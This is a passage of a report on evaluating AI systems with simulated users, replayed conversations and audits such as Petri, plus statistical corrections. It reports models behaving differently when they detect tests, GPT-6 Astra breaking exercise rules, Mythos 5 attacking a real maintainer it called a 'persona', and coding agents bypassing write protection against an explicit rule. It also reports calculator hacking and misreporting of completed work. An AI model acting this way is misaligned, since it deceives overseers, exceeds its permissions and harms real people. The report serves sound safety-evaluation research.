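For a system that a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how many errors the person detects and how well their attention lasts. Neither can be measured just by counting how often the person overrules the AI system. Suppose ten of 100 orders are harmful, and two pharmacists each reject ten orders. One rejects eight harmful orders and two good ones, while the other rejects one harmful order and nine good ones.

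The main objection to tests with people is their cost, which is especially high when errors are rare. If one order in 500 is harmful and a pharmacist reviews 200 a day, testers need about 250 working days to observe 100 harmful orders. They could plant more harmful orders, but a pharmacist who keeps finding errors is likely to stay more alert than usual. A clone could reduce the cost, but it is least likely to respond as a person would when errors are rare and follow long quiet periods. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated partners probably underrepresent fatigue, emotional states and cognitive biases, and they don't accept them as a substitute for a final test with people. They answer the objection about cost by requiring that test only for systems that are close to deployment or in a field with no human results yet.

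Kulveit and colleagues also expect that wider use of simulated partners will encourage researchers to check and improve them. That may happen, but a company whose cheap simulation gives good results also has a reason to skip the expensive test. Their paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

Even an unrealistically attentive simulated operator can reveal some faults. If a clone that reads every word on the pharmacist's screen can't identify a dangerous order, the screen may lack the information she needs. Developers can fix that before they recruit anyone, and they can do the same for a car that signals for help so late that even the reference driver would crash.

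### Behaviours without a validated simulation

The models in this section cover only part of what operators do, and the comparisons with people are limited.

| Behaviour | Closest simulation | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Braking when a car cuts in | The two driver models in Regulation 157 | Both differed from real drivers in 38 near-crashes |
| Reacting while watching the road | NIEON | Waymo estimated response times from attentive drivers |
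| Staying silent in front of a superior | TEAM-SimHRA | Two accidents, with a moderator steering towards the record |
| Directing air traffic | AI controllers in the UK twin | Assessors judged their skill, not their resemblance to people |
| Losing attention or tiring during a shift | None of these | None |
| Deciding when to overrule an AI system | None of these | None |
| Taking back control after doing something else | None of these | None |

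Workload is a partial exception, because researchers have used the UK twin to develop a tool that estimates how much mental effort each aircraft demands of a controller. The tool could help testers find moments when a controller is likely to be overloaded, but it doesn't simulate what the controller would then do. Training is another gap, because testers can tell a language model in a written role that it has years of experience without giving it the habits that such experience builds.

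Designers can sometimes make these gaps matter less by assuming that the operator won't respond. Under Regulation 157, if the driver ignores the request to take over, the car must reduce the danger by itself and be able to stop. The pharmacist's approval works the same way if orders go out only after she approves them. This protects patients when she is absent or distracted, but not when she approves a harmful order because the chatbot has always been right before.

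## Replayed conversations and the problem of recognised tests

Even if a clone behaves exactly like Walter, the pharmacy's chatbot may detect from other clues that it isn't talking to a customer. It might look up his last order and find a record that is too tidy, or get an answer from the drug database in an unusual format. If it then behaves differently than it would with real customers, the test result won't apply to them.

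Suppose the chatbot gives bad advice in a share $u$ of conversations when it doesn't recognise the test and in a share $e$ when it does. If it recognises the test in a share $a$ of conversations, the testers measure

$$(1-a)\,u + a\,e = u + a\,(e-u).$$

For example, suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to 40% of patients on warfarin, but to only 10% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the measured rate of bad advice will be 25% instead of 40%. This error disappears if the chatbot never recognises the test or behaves the same way when it does.

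### Evaluation awareness and simulation awareness

A target system has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, and simulation awareness when it recognises that the people or services it meets are not real. It can have one without the other. A pilot flying a real plane with an examiner on board knows about the test, while a pilot playing with a flight simulator at home knows that nobody can get hurt.

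These two beliefs tend to bias a test in opposite directions. A chatbot that suspects an evaluation will probably be more careful than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. If it decides instead that Walter doesn't exist, it may not ask about his other medicines, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in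 a simulated test, but guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and did it.

The evidence on simulation awareness comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The model often reasoned about whether parts of its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for breaking the exercise's rules. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may explain some of the rule-breaking, but can't say how much.

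A model's stated reason may also be an excuse. GPT-6 Astra described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. Some of the flaws it pointed out in the simulation didn't exist. For example, it claimed that a string had to be fake because it was 63 characters long, but the string had the correct 64. The researchers' tools also missed some of its statements about simulation when scanning whole transcripts, so the team began checking each message and reasoning block separately.

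A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigate such a case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model called the real people it was attacking "personas".

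The researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. But even with 16 pieces of added information, it continued the attack in every observed run. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because its simulation awareness was too high to trust the results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated. For the pharmacy chain, a chatbot that mistakes the real Walter for a clone would be worse than one that recognises the clone.

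### How Petri works

In the customer-service tests, a language model plays the customer while ordinary software runs the shop. Many safety tests have no such software, so a language model has to invent the surroundings too. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that SIM-VAIL also used, gives this job to an auditor model. An audit of the pharmacy's chatbot would run like this:

1. The tester writes a seed instruction, which tells the auditor model what to look for. It might be whether the chatbot recommends a painkiller without asking about other medicines.
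2. The auditor model invents the setting. It writes the deployer's instructions to the chatbot and defines the tools the chatbot can use.
3. The auditor model writes Walter's first message.
4. When the chatbot uses a tool, for example to open Walter's patient record, the auditor model makes up the result.
5. The conversation continues up to a limit. The auditor model can normally also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
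6. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on measures such as how concerning the chatbot's behavior was.

The auditor model has to keep these inventions consistent. If Walter's record lists warfarin the first time but not the second, the chatbot has a clue that the record is invented. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits.

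The results also depend on what the auditor model reads. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) audited coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. For the other two pairs, the scores were close to the minimum with or without the codebase. Giving the auditor only the abstract of a paper about reward hacking raised the scores. The target systems were the same throughout, so a Petri score depends on the auditor as well as the target. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if both audits used the same auditor model and gave it the same material.

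### Making audits more realistic

Counting how often a target system voices suspicion gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers therefore also use the realism win rate. A judge model compares pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 50% means that it can't tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues use a copy of the target model as the judge, and regard the result as closer to an upper bound on awareness, since a model may be able to spot a test when asked without having noticed it during the conversation.

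To make audits more convincing, they developed a method called critique refinement, which works on every message or tool result before the target sees it:

1. The auditor model writes a draft.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation so far and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor model revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target model compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.
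5. In the main version of the method, this happens twice for each of four separate drafts. The four winners then compete in a knockout, and the overall winner goes into the conversation.

One message therefore takes about 30 model calls instead of one. Walter's clone might first draft a message that introduces him as a 71-year-old man with knee pain and politely asks for a recommendation. After a few rounds, it might just write "knee is killing me, what can i take".

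Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the method with 149 seed instructions.

| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

This is a clear improvement, but copies of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit more than nine times in ten. Part of the reason may be that the real transcripts were ordinary chats from WildChat, so the subject alone could identify an audit about sabotage. To keep the subject the same, the researchers also recreated 50 real coding sessions from their first messages. The win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still stayed below 20% with either critique refinement or realistic software around the target, so something other than the subject must make the audits recognisable.

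As the audits became more realistic, they followed their seed instructions less closely. This was especially true with GPT-5.5, whose critiques mentioned the audit's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In the pharmacy's case, a very natural chat about gardening and knees might never reach the question of medicines.

Critique refinement also changed which faults the audits found. In ordinary audits, the harm was often explicit in a request, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm was part of routine work, the model complied more often. GPT-5.5's behavior became less concerning on average, largely because the realistic audits lacked the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. The situations changed along with the realism, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of evaluation awareness alone.

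The method is also partly circular, because copies of the target model improve the messages, choose among them and then judge the result. That makes sense when the aim is to convince that particular model, but a different judge might notice what the target model missed. Using copies this way also gives the target model some influence over its own test, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model had tried to exploit this.

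### Continuing a real session

An auditor model has less to invent if it takes over a real conversation partway through. Lim and Neo (2026) developed this method, which they call continuation audits, in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They used recorded sessions from SWE-Chat, a public dataset of developers working with coding agents.

1. The researchers convert the sessions to a common format.
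2. They write a seed instruction about one behavior, such as editing files when the developer has only asked questions.
3. A language model chooses a natural point to cut the session, just after the agent has finished a turn.
4. The auditor model reads everything before the cut and continues as the developer, in the same tone. It also makes up the results of the agent's tools. The audit lasts for at most three exchanges.
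5. Judge models read the whole transcript but score only what the target system did after the cut.

Combining 100 sessions with three seed instructions and three target models produced 900 audits. In a sample of 90, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that Petri invented. In 5 of the 900 audits, a target model voiced a possible suspicion that it was being tested, but none said so outright. The same check flagged 1 of 100 real sessions.

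These figures are less impressive than they look, because the judge read the real opening together with the invented continuation. About 92% of the variation in the win rate came from differences between the original sessions. The figures therefore show that a few invented turns don't make a real transcript look fake, but not that the invented turns would look real on their own. The judge was a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so these win rates can't be compared with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues.

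The audits revealed differences between the target models. In 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, all three got around the write protection on a file they needed to change. After Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

Every session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but none of the target models was a Claude model. A target might behave differently because it detected that it hadn't written the agent's earlier messages, and the check for suspicion wouldn't reveal this. In some audits, the auditor model never created an opportunity to misbehave, so the target may have passed only because it had none.

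### Replaying conversations before a release

Replay uses no simulated user. In June 2026, OpenAI published a replay method called Deployment Simulation, which predicts how often a new model will misbehave once it replaces an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. **Keep the opening.** The developers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each message and everything before it.
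2. **Remove the old reply.** They delete the old model's answer and the rest of the conversation.
3. **Generate a new reply.** The new model answers the user's last message.
4. **Score it.** Judge models check the new replies for known faults, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds of fault.
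5. **Compare.** After the release, the same judge models score the new model's real conversations, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

The researchers measure the error of a forecast $\hat r$ against the actual rate $r$ as

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right).$$

For GPT-5.4, they predicted 36.5 replies with harassment per 100,000 and later found 63.4, an error of about 1.7 times.

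The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They excluded conversations with file attachments, from large companies' accounts, and from the API that other businesses use to build products. The sample would therefore leave out a pharmacy chatbot built on an OpenAI model, whose customers may ask quite different things from ChatGPT users.

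Since the openings are real, they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. However, the replayed conversations were GPT-5.2's own, so this comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

Replay is harder when the target system uses tools, because a new model may request something that the old one never looked up. Letting the new model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator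 could consult the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the actual rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

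The comparison covers only thirteen cases. In three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed, it predicted no direction because neither model produced any extremist content on its prompts. In the ten cases where it made a prediction, it was right seven times and replay was right nine times. Failing to detect a change is a weakness in a safety test, but the comparison doesn't show that Challenging Prompts is no better than chance.

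Assuming that fault rates will stay the same as the previous model's is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were more accurate than this baseline for 11 of 20 faults, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but developers don't know before a release which faults those will be.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test, because the researchers made the others after the outcomes were known. They improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but finalised the new forecasts before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse.

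The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because developers can fix their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year.

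OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that all the forecasts together were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that the method can't measure faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Developers need other tests for rare but disastrous faults, including tests designed to provoke them.

### Replay with public conversations

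Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for chats from 2023 and 2024 with much older models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a large weakness that the average hides. For six faults that mostly concern tools or longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of this kind of work. An outside tester could reasonably use WildChat to estimate how often a model makes offensive remarks, but not how often a coding agent lies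 about having finished.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often their replies had any problem. Eleven of these models already had Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Replayed everyday chats may therefore give some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that the rankings may instead agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as making things up. In that case, a good overall score would be weak evidence that a model is free of the rarer and more serious faults Petri is meant to find.

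### One conversation, tested by each method

Suppose the real Walter once asked a pharmacy chain's old chatbot what he could take for his knee. The chatbot asked how long the knee had hurt, and he wrote "since sunday, gardening". It recommended ibuprofen, and he thanked it and left. The chain now wants to test a new chatbot.

In a replay, the new chatbot gets the conversation up to "since sunday, gardening" and writes the next reply. It asks whether Walter takes any other medicines, which is a better reply than the old one. But his thanks were a response to the old reply and make no sense after the new one, so the test has to stop there, without showing whether he would have mentioned the warfarin.

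A clone of Walter can answer the question, so the conversation can run to its end. But a model writes all of his messages, including the opening, and it may give more information than he would volunteer. A continuation audit would keep his real opening and have a model write only his later messages. The model could imitate the style of his opening, but the opening contains no evidence of how he would answer the question about medicines.

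| | Replay | Clone | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Real | Invented | Real |
| Customer's answer to the new chatbot | None | Invented | Invented |
| What testers need | Past conversations | A profile | Past conversations |
| Best use | Rates of faults that show in a single reply | Whole conversations, including with a new product | Steering a realistic session towards one fault |

A replay can miss most of the bad advice because it lacks the customer's answer. Suppose 100 customers on warfarin have conversations that open like Walter's. The new chatbot immediately recommends ibuprofen to 10 of them and asks the other 90 about their medicines. Thirty of those 90 say they take nothing else, because they don't think of warfarin, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to them too. The true rate of bad advice is 40%, but a replay shows only 10%. Clones that always mention the warfarin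 when asked also give 10%, so the two methods would agree on the wrong rate.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their judge models scored only the last reply in each conversation, so we can learn little from this about harm that builds up over many replies, as it did for Nadia.

Replay also discards what the user wrote after the old reply. Such messages show whether real users were satisfied, according to research cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). The chain could use them to check its clones by comparing a clone's next message with the one the customer actually sent, as Chen did with sales conversations. This would show whether the clones mention their warfarin too readily, but only when replying to the old chatbot.

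## Combining many clone runs with a few human trials

Comparing clones with real customers can show that the clones are wrong, and it can also help correct the test result. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot takes refill orders, and a conversation succeeds if the right order is in the system at the end. The chain tests the chatbot with clones of 10,000 customers, and 78% succeed. It can afford only 200 human trials. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements.

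### What more clone runs can't fix

Let $b$ be the clones' bias, $\sigma_C^2$ the variance of a single clone's result and $N$ the number of clones. The average squared error of a clone test is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N}.$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the true success rate is 64%, then $b = 0.14$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.78 \times 0.22 \approx 0.17$. Going from 100 clones to 10,000 reduces the typical error (the square root of the expression) only from 14.6 points to 14.0, but it reduces the 95% margin of error from 8 points to 0.8. The result looks ten times as precise but is hardly any closer to the truth. Wei and Zhu (2026) describe the same danger for simulated survey answers in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*.

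### The correction

The chain now picks 200 customers at random. Each of them orders a refill through the chatbot, and a clone of the same customer places the same order. Prediction-powered inference estimates the success rate as

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde C_j}_{\text{average of many clones}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - C_i)}_{\text{correction from the pairs}}.$$

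Here $\theta$ is the true success rate among the chain's customers, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimate. $N = 10{,}000$ is the number of customers for whom the chain has only a clone, and $\tilde C_j$ is the result of the $j$-th of these clones, 1 for success and 0 for failure. $n = 200$ is the number of pairs, and $Y_i$ and $C_i$ are the results of the person and the clone in the $i$-th pair.

If both sets of clones represent the same population, their averages cancel out in the long run, leaving the average human result, so the estimate is right on average however bad the clones are. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling, where statisticians have long used models in this way.

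Suppose the 200 pairs turn out like this:

| | Clone succeeded | Clone failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person succeeded | 113 | 19 | 132 |
| Person failed | 47 | 21 | 68 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The customers' clones succeeded 80% of the time and the customers themselves 66%, so the clones' success rate is 14 points too high. Clones in general succeeded 78% of the time, so the corrected estimate is $78 - 14 = 64\%$. This is lower than the customers' 66% because their clones did slightly better than clones in general, which suggests the 200 orders were a little easier than usual.

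The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-C}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_{Y-C}^2$ is the variance of the difference between a person's result and the clone's. Person and clone disagree in 66 of the 200 pairs, so $\sigma_{Y-C}^2 = 0.33 - 0.14^2 \approx 0.31$. The 95% margin is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.31}{200}} \approx 0.078,$$

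or 7.8 points. With the 200 people alone it would have been 6.6 points, so adding 10,000 clones has made the estimate less precise. The clones predict their originals so poorly that subtracting their results adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the clones count:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar C_N - \bar C_n).$$

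$\bar Y$ is the people's average, $\bar C_N$ is the average of the 10,000 clones, and $\bar C_n$ is the average of the 200 paired clones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the clones. The best $\lambda$ can be estimated from the data and is about 0.21 here.

| Estimate | Success rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clones alone | 78.0% | 0.8 |
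| 200 people alone | 66.0% | 6.6 |
| Full correction, $\lambda = 1$ | 64.0% | 7.8 |
| Weighted correction, $\lambda = 0.21$ | 65.6% | 6.4 |

In large samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the people alone. In this example it is barely more precise.

### How many human trials clones can save

The possible gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a person's result and the paired clone's result. Write $\sigma_Y^2$ for the variance of the human results. If clone runs are unlimited, the variance of the weighted estimate is

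$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_C + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2\right).$$

It is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_C$. Putting this value back in gives

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2).$$

The first factor is the variance with people alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) derives the same factor $1-\rho^2$ for a fixed set of test cases. With clones, testers need only $n(1-\rho^2)$ human trials to match the precision of $n$ human trials alone, which saves a share $\rho^2$ of the human trials.

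| Correlation $\rho$ | Human trials saved | Trials needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 192 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 72 |

In the pharmacy example $\rho$ is about 0.2, similar to what Peng and colleagues found for individual clones' survey answers. All those clone runs therefore replace about eight people, and running more would add little. With a limited number of clones the saving is $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$, so ten clones per paired person already provide 91% of the possible gain.

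The $\rho$ in this formula has to come from single trials. The 0.77 that Dou and colleagues found for group averages can't be used here, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations that the clones would have to predict.

Chance limits how many human trials even perfect clones can save. Suppose half of the customers succeed 90% of the time and the other half 38% of the time, and every clone has the same chance of success as its original. A person and their clone can still get different results by chance, so the correlation $\rho$ is only 0.29 and the clones save 9% of the human trials. If testers run each clone many times and use its average result, $\rho$ rises to 0.54 and the saving to 29%. The remaining variation comes from chance in the human conversations, which no clone can predict.

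### Designing the paired trials

For the pharmacy chain, the whole procedure would look like this:

1. Draw customers at random from the people who will use the chatbot, and keep a list of everyone invited.
2. Build each clone from information the chain has about all its customers, before the person talks to the chatbot.
3. Have the person place an order, and have a pharmacist check the result.
4. Have the clone place the same order with the same version of the chatbot.
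5. Run clones of many other customers, built and scored in the same way.
6. Calculate the weighted estimate and its margin.

The pharmacist's check matters because the method treats the human results as correct. If a judge model scored both the people and the clones, the correction would remove the error from the clones' behavior but not the error from the judge's scoring.

**The volunteers have to represent the population of interest.** Suppose a third of the customers are over 65, and the clones are 32 points too optimistic about them and 5 points too optimistic about everyone else. The average bias is then 14 points. If only a tenth of the volunteers are over 65, the measured bias is 7.7 points, and the full correction gives about 70% instead of 64%. Such uneven errors do occur. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested simulated users of a search system and found that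 a prompted simulator got a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none. A sample with too few people who struggle to find relevant passages would make these simulators look more accurate than they are.

The pharmacy chain knows its customers' ages, so it can weight the older volunteers more heavily. It can't correct the results this way if people drop out because the chatbot is failing them and the testers discard the unfinished trials. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated data in which whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself. With a related correction method, their 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. They recommend withholding a corrected estimate when its assumptions aren't credible. The chain should count an abandoned order as a failure.

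A correction that fixes the overall estimate can still be wrong for particular groups. In the example, subtracting 14 points from every clone result would leave the figure for customers over 65 still 18 points too high and make the figure for the others 9 points too low. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a nutrition survey, where a correction for the whole population reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. To learn how the chatbot does with people like Walter, the chain needs enough of them in the paired sample to estimate a separate correction for that group.

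**The human trials used for the correction must not be used to build the clones.** If testers write a clone's profile after reading the person's conversation, the clone will resemble its original more closely than the 10,000 other clones resemble theirs. The pairs might then show a bias of 4 points when the real bias is 14, and the full correction would give 74%. The same problem arises if testers train the clones on the human trials and then reuse those trials for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of splitting 1,000 human answers between training and correction, and the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

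Mixing up which clone belongs to which person leaves the average difference unchanged, so the estimate is still right on average. But $\rho$ falls to about zero, so the clones no longer reduce the number of human trials needed.

Zhou and colleagues already have much of the data for such a correction, since people and simulated customers did the same τ-bench tasks with the same agent. But the simulated customers were not modeled on those particular people, so the correlation would show how well simulated customers predict which tasks are hard. That may be enough for comparing agents.

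**A new version of the target system needs new human trials.** Suppose an updated chatbot asks more questions before it places an order. The clones answer them all, and their success rate rises from 78% to 88%. With the old 14-point correction, the estimated rate for real customers is 74%, up from 64%. But many real customers give up halfway through the questions, so their true rate is 62% and the bias is now 26 points. If the chain relied on the old correction, it would launch an update that made its service worse.

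In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a common way of training simulators on past conversations makes them biased, and that the variance of the measurements can grow geometrically when the agent behaves differently from the one in those conversations.

Emmenegger and colleagues use human trials from earlier tasks to learn how automated scores relate to human ones, then correct the result with human labels from the new task. They tested this on ratings of chatbots' answers about the 2024 US election, with GPT-5-mini providing the automated scores. The new labels are needed because a correction carried over from earlier tasks would introduce bias whenever the errors differ between tasks. The approach improves on the ordinary weighted method only if the relationship between automated and human scores is curved, because the weight already accounts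 for a straight-line relationship.

### Savings in published studies

Krsteski and colleagues applied corrections to simulated survey responses, using 100 human answers to each of three questions about diet, standard of living and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, their four ways of simulating respondents gave average errors of 35% to 86%. The weighted correction reduced these to 3% to 5%.

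Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. A random sample of 100 people has no systematic error, and the estimated weights on the simulated answers were low, averaging 0.05 to 0.3 depending on the question. A more useful baseline is the estimate from the 100 people alone. Studies usually report the improvement over that baseline as the gain in effective sample size, which is the percentage of extra people that would have made the human-only estimate equally precise. With a gain of $g$, the same precision takes a share $g/(1+g)$ fewer human answers.

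Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, one on health and one on opinions. They made predictions for the respondents and for more than three million people in census data, using either language models or conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys.

| Study and outcome | Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample size | Human answers saved |
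|---|---|---|---|
| Krsteski and colleagues, diet | Language model with personas | 14.2% | 12% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, average of three questions | Language model with personas | 6.9% | 6% |
| Wei and Zhu, health | Best language model | 2.6% | 3% |
| Wei and Zhu, health | Statistical model | 12.2% | 11% |
| Wei and Zhu, opinions | Best language model | 2.8% | 3% |
| Wei and Zhu, opinions | Statistical model | 7.5% | 7% |

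The 14.2% is the best result in Krsteski and colleagues' comparison. With $\lambda = 1$, all four ways of simulating respondents made the estimates less precise than using people's responses alone, reducing the effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%.

The gains in Wei and Zhu's study are also averages over many outcomes, and they were usually smaller for estimates of how two things, such as age and health, are related. Clones that help estimate the chatbot's overall success rate may therefore add little to an estimate of how much worse it does with older customers.

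The better results with statistical models suggest that a chain with plenty of past human trials should consider training a simple model on them instead of building clones, since the correction works with any source of predictions. Clones are most useful when the question is new. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini, without needing any training data of its own, predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

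*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) applies the same approach to A/B tests, using simulated customers to reduce the number of people in a test without replacing them entirely. The benefit again depends on how well the predictions correlate with real outcomes.

These results are for single answers or choices. Luck affects a conversation with a chatbot more, which lowers $\rho$, but errands also differ in difficulty, and clones may predict those differences fairly well, which could raise it. A pilot with a few dozen pairs would let the chain estimate $\rho$ roughly before paying for thousands of clone runs. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the chain would do better to spend the money on a few more people.

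### Rare harms and the rule of three

The correction doesn't help much with harms so rare that the human trials contain none. Suppose the chatbot orders a dangerous dose for one customer in several thousand. This probably won't happen to any person or clone in 200 pairs. If it doesn't, every difference $Y_i - C_i$ is zero, and so is the estimated variance of the correction. The formula would then give a very narrow margin even though the chain has learned little about the danger to people.

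The rule of three gives a more honest answer. It is a shortcut for the calculation used earlier for the chatbot Ash. If $n$ independent trials, each with the same probability $p$ of harm, produce no harm at all, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 200 human trials without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The chain would need about 3,000 trials without harm to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. The approximation is poor for very small samples. For the six conversations in the audit of Ash, it would give 50% instead of the exact 39%.

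If 100,000 clone runs produce no harm, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the probability of harm to clones. This bound applies to people only if they face the same probability. Suppose one customer in 500 calls warfarin "my blood pills", and the chatbot takes this to mean blood pressure tablets and makes a dangerous mistake. If the model that plays the customers always writes "warfarin", the mistake will never occur, however many clones the chain runs. A random sample of 200 people has about a 33% chance of including at least one customer who says "my blood pills".

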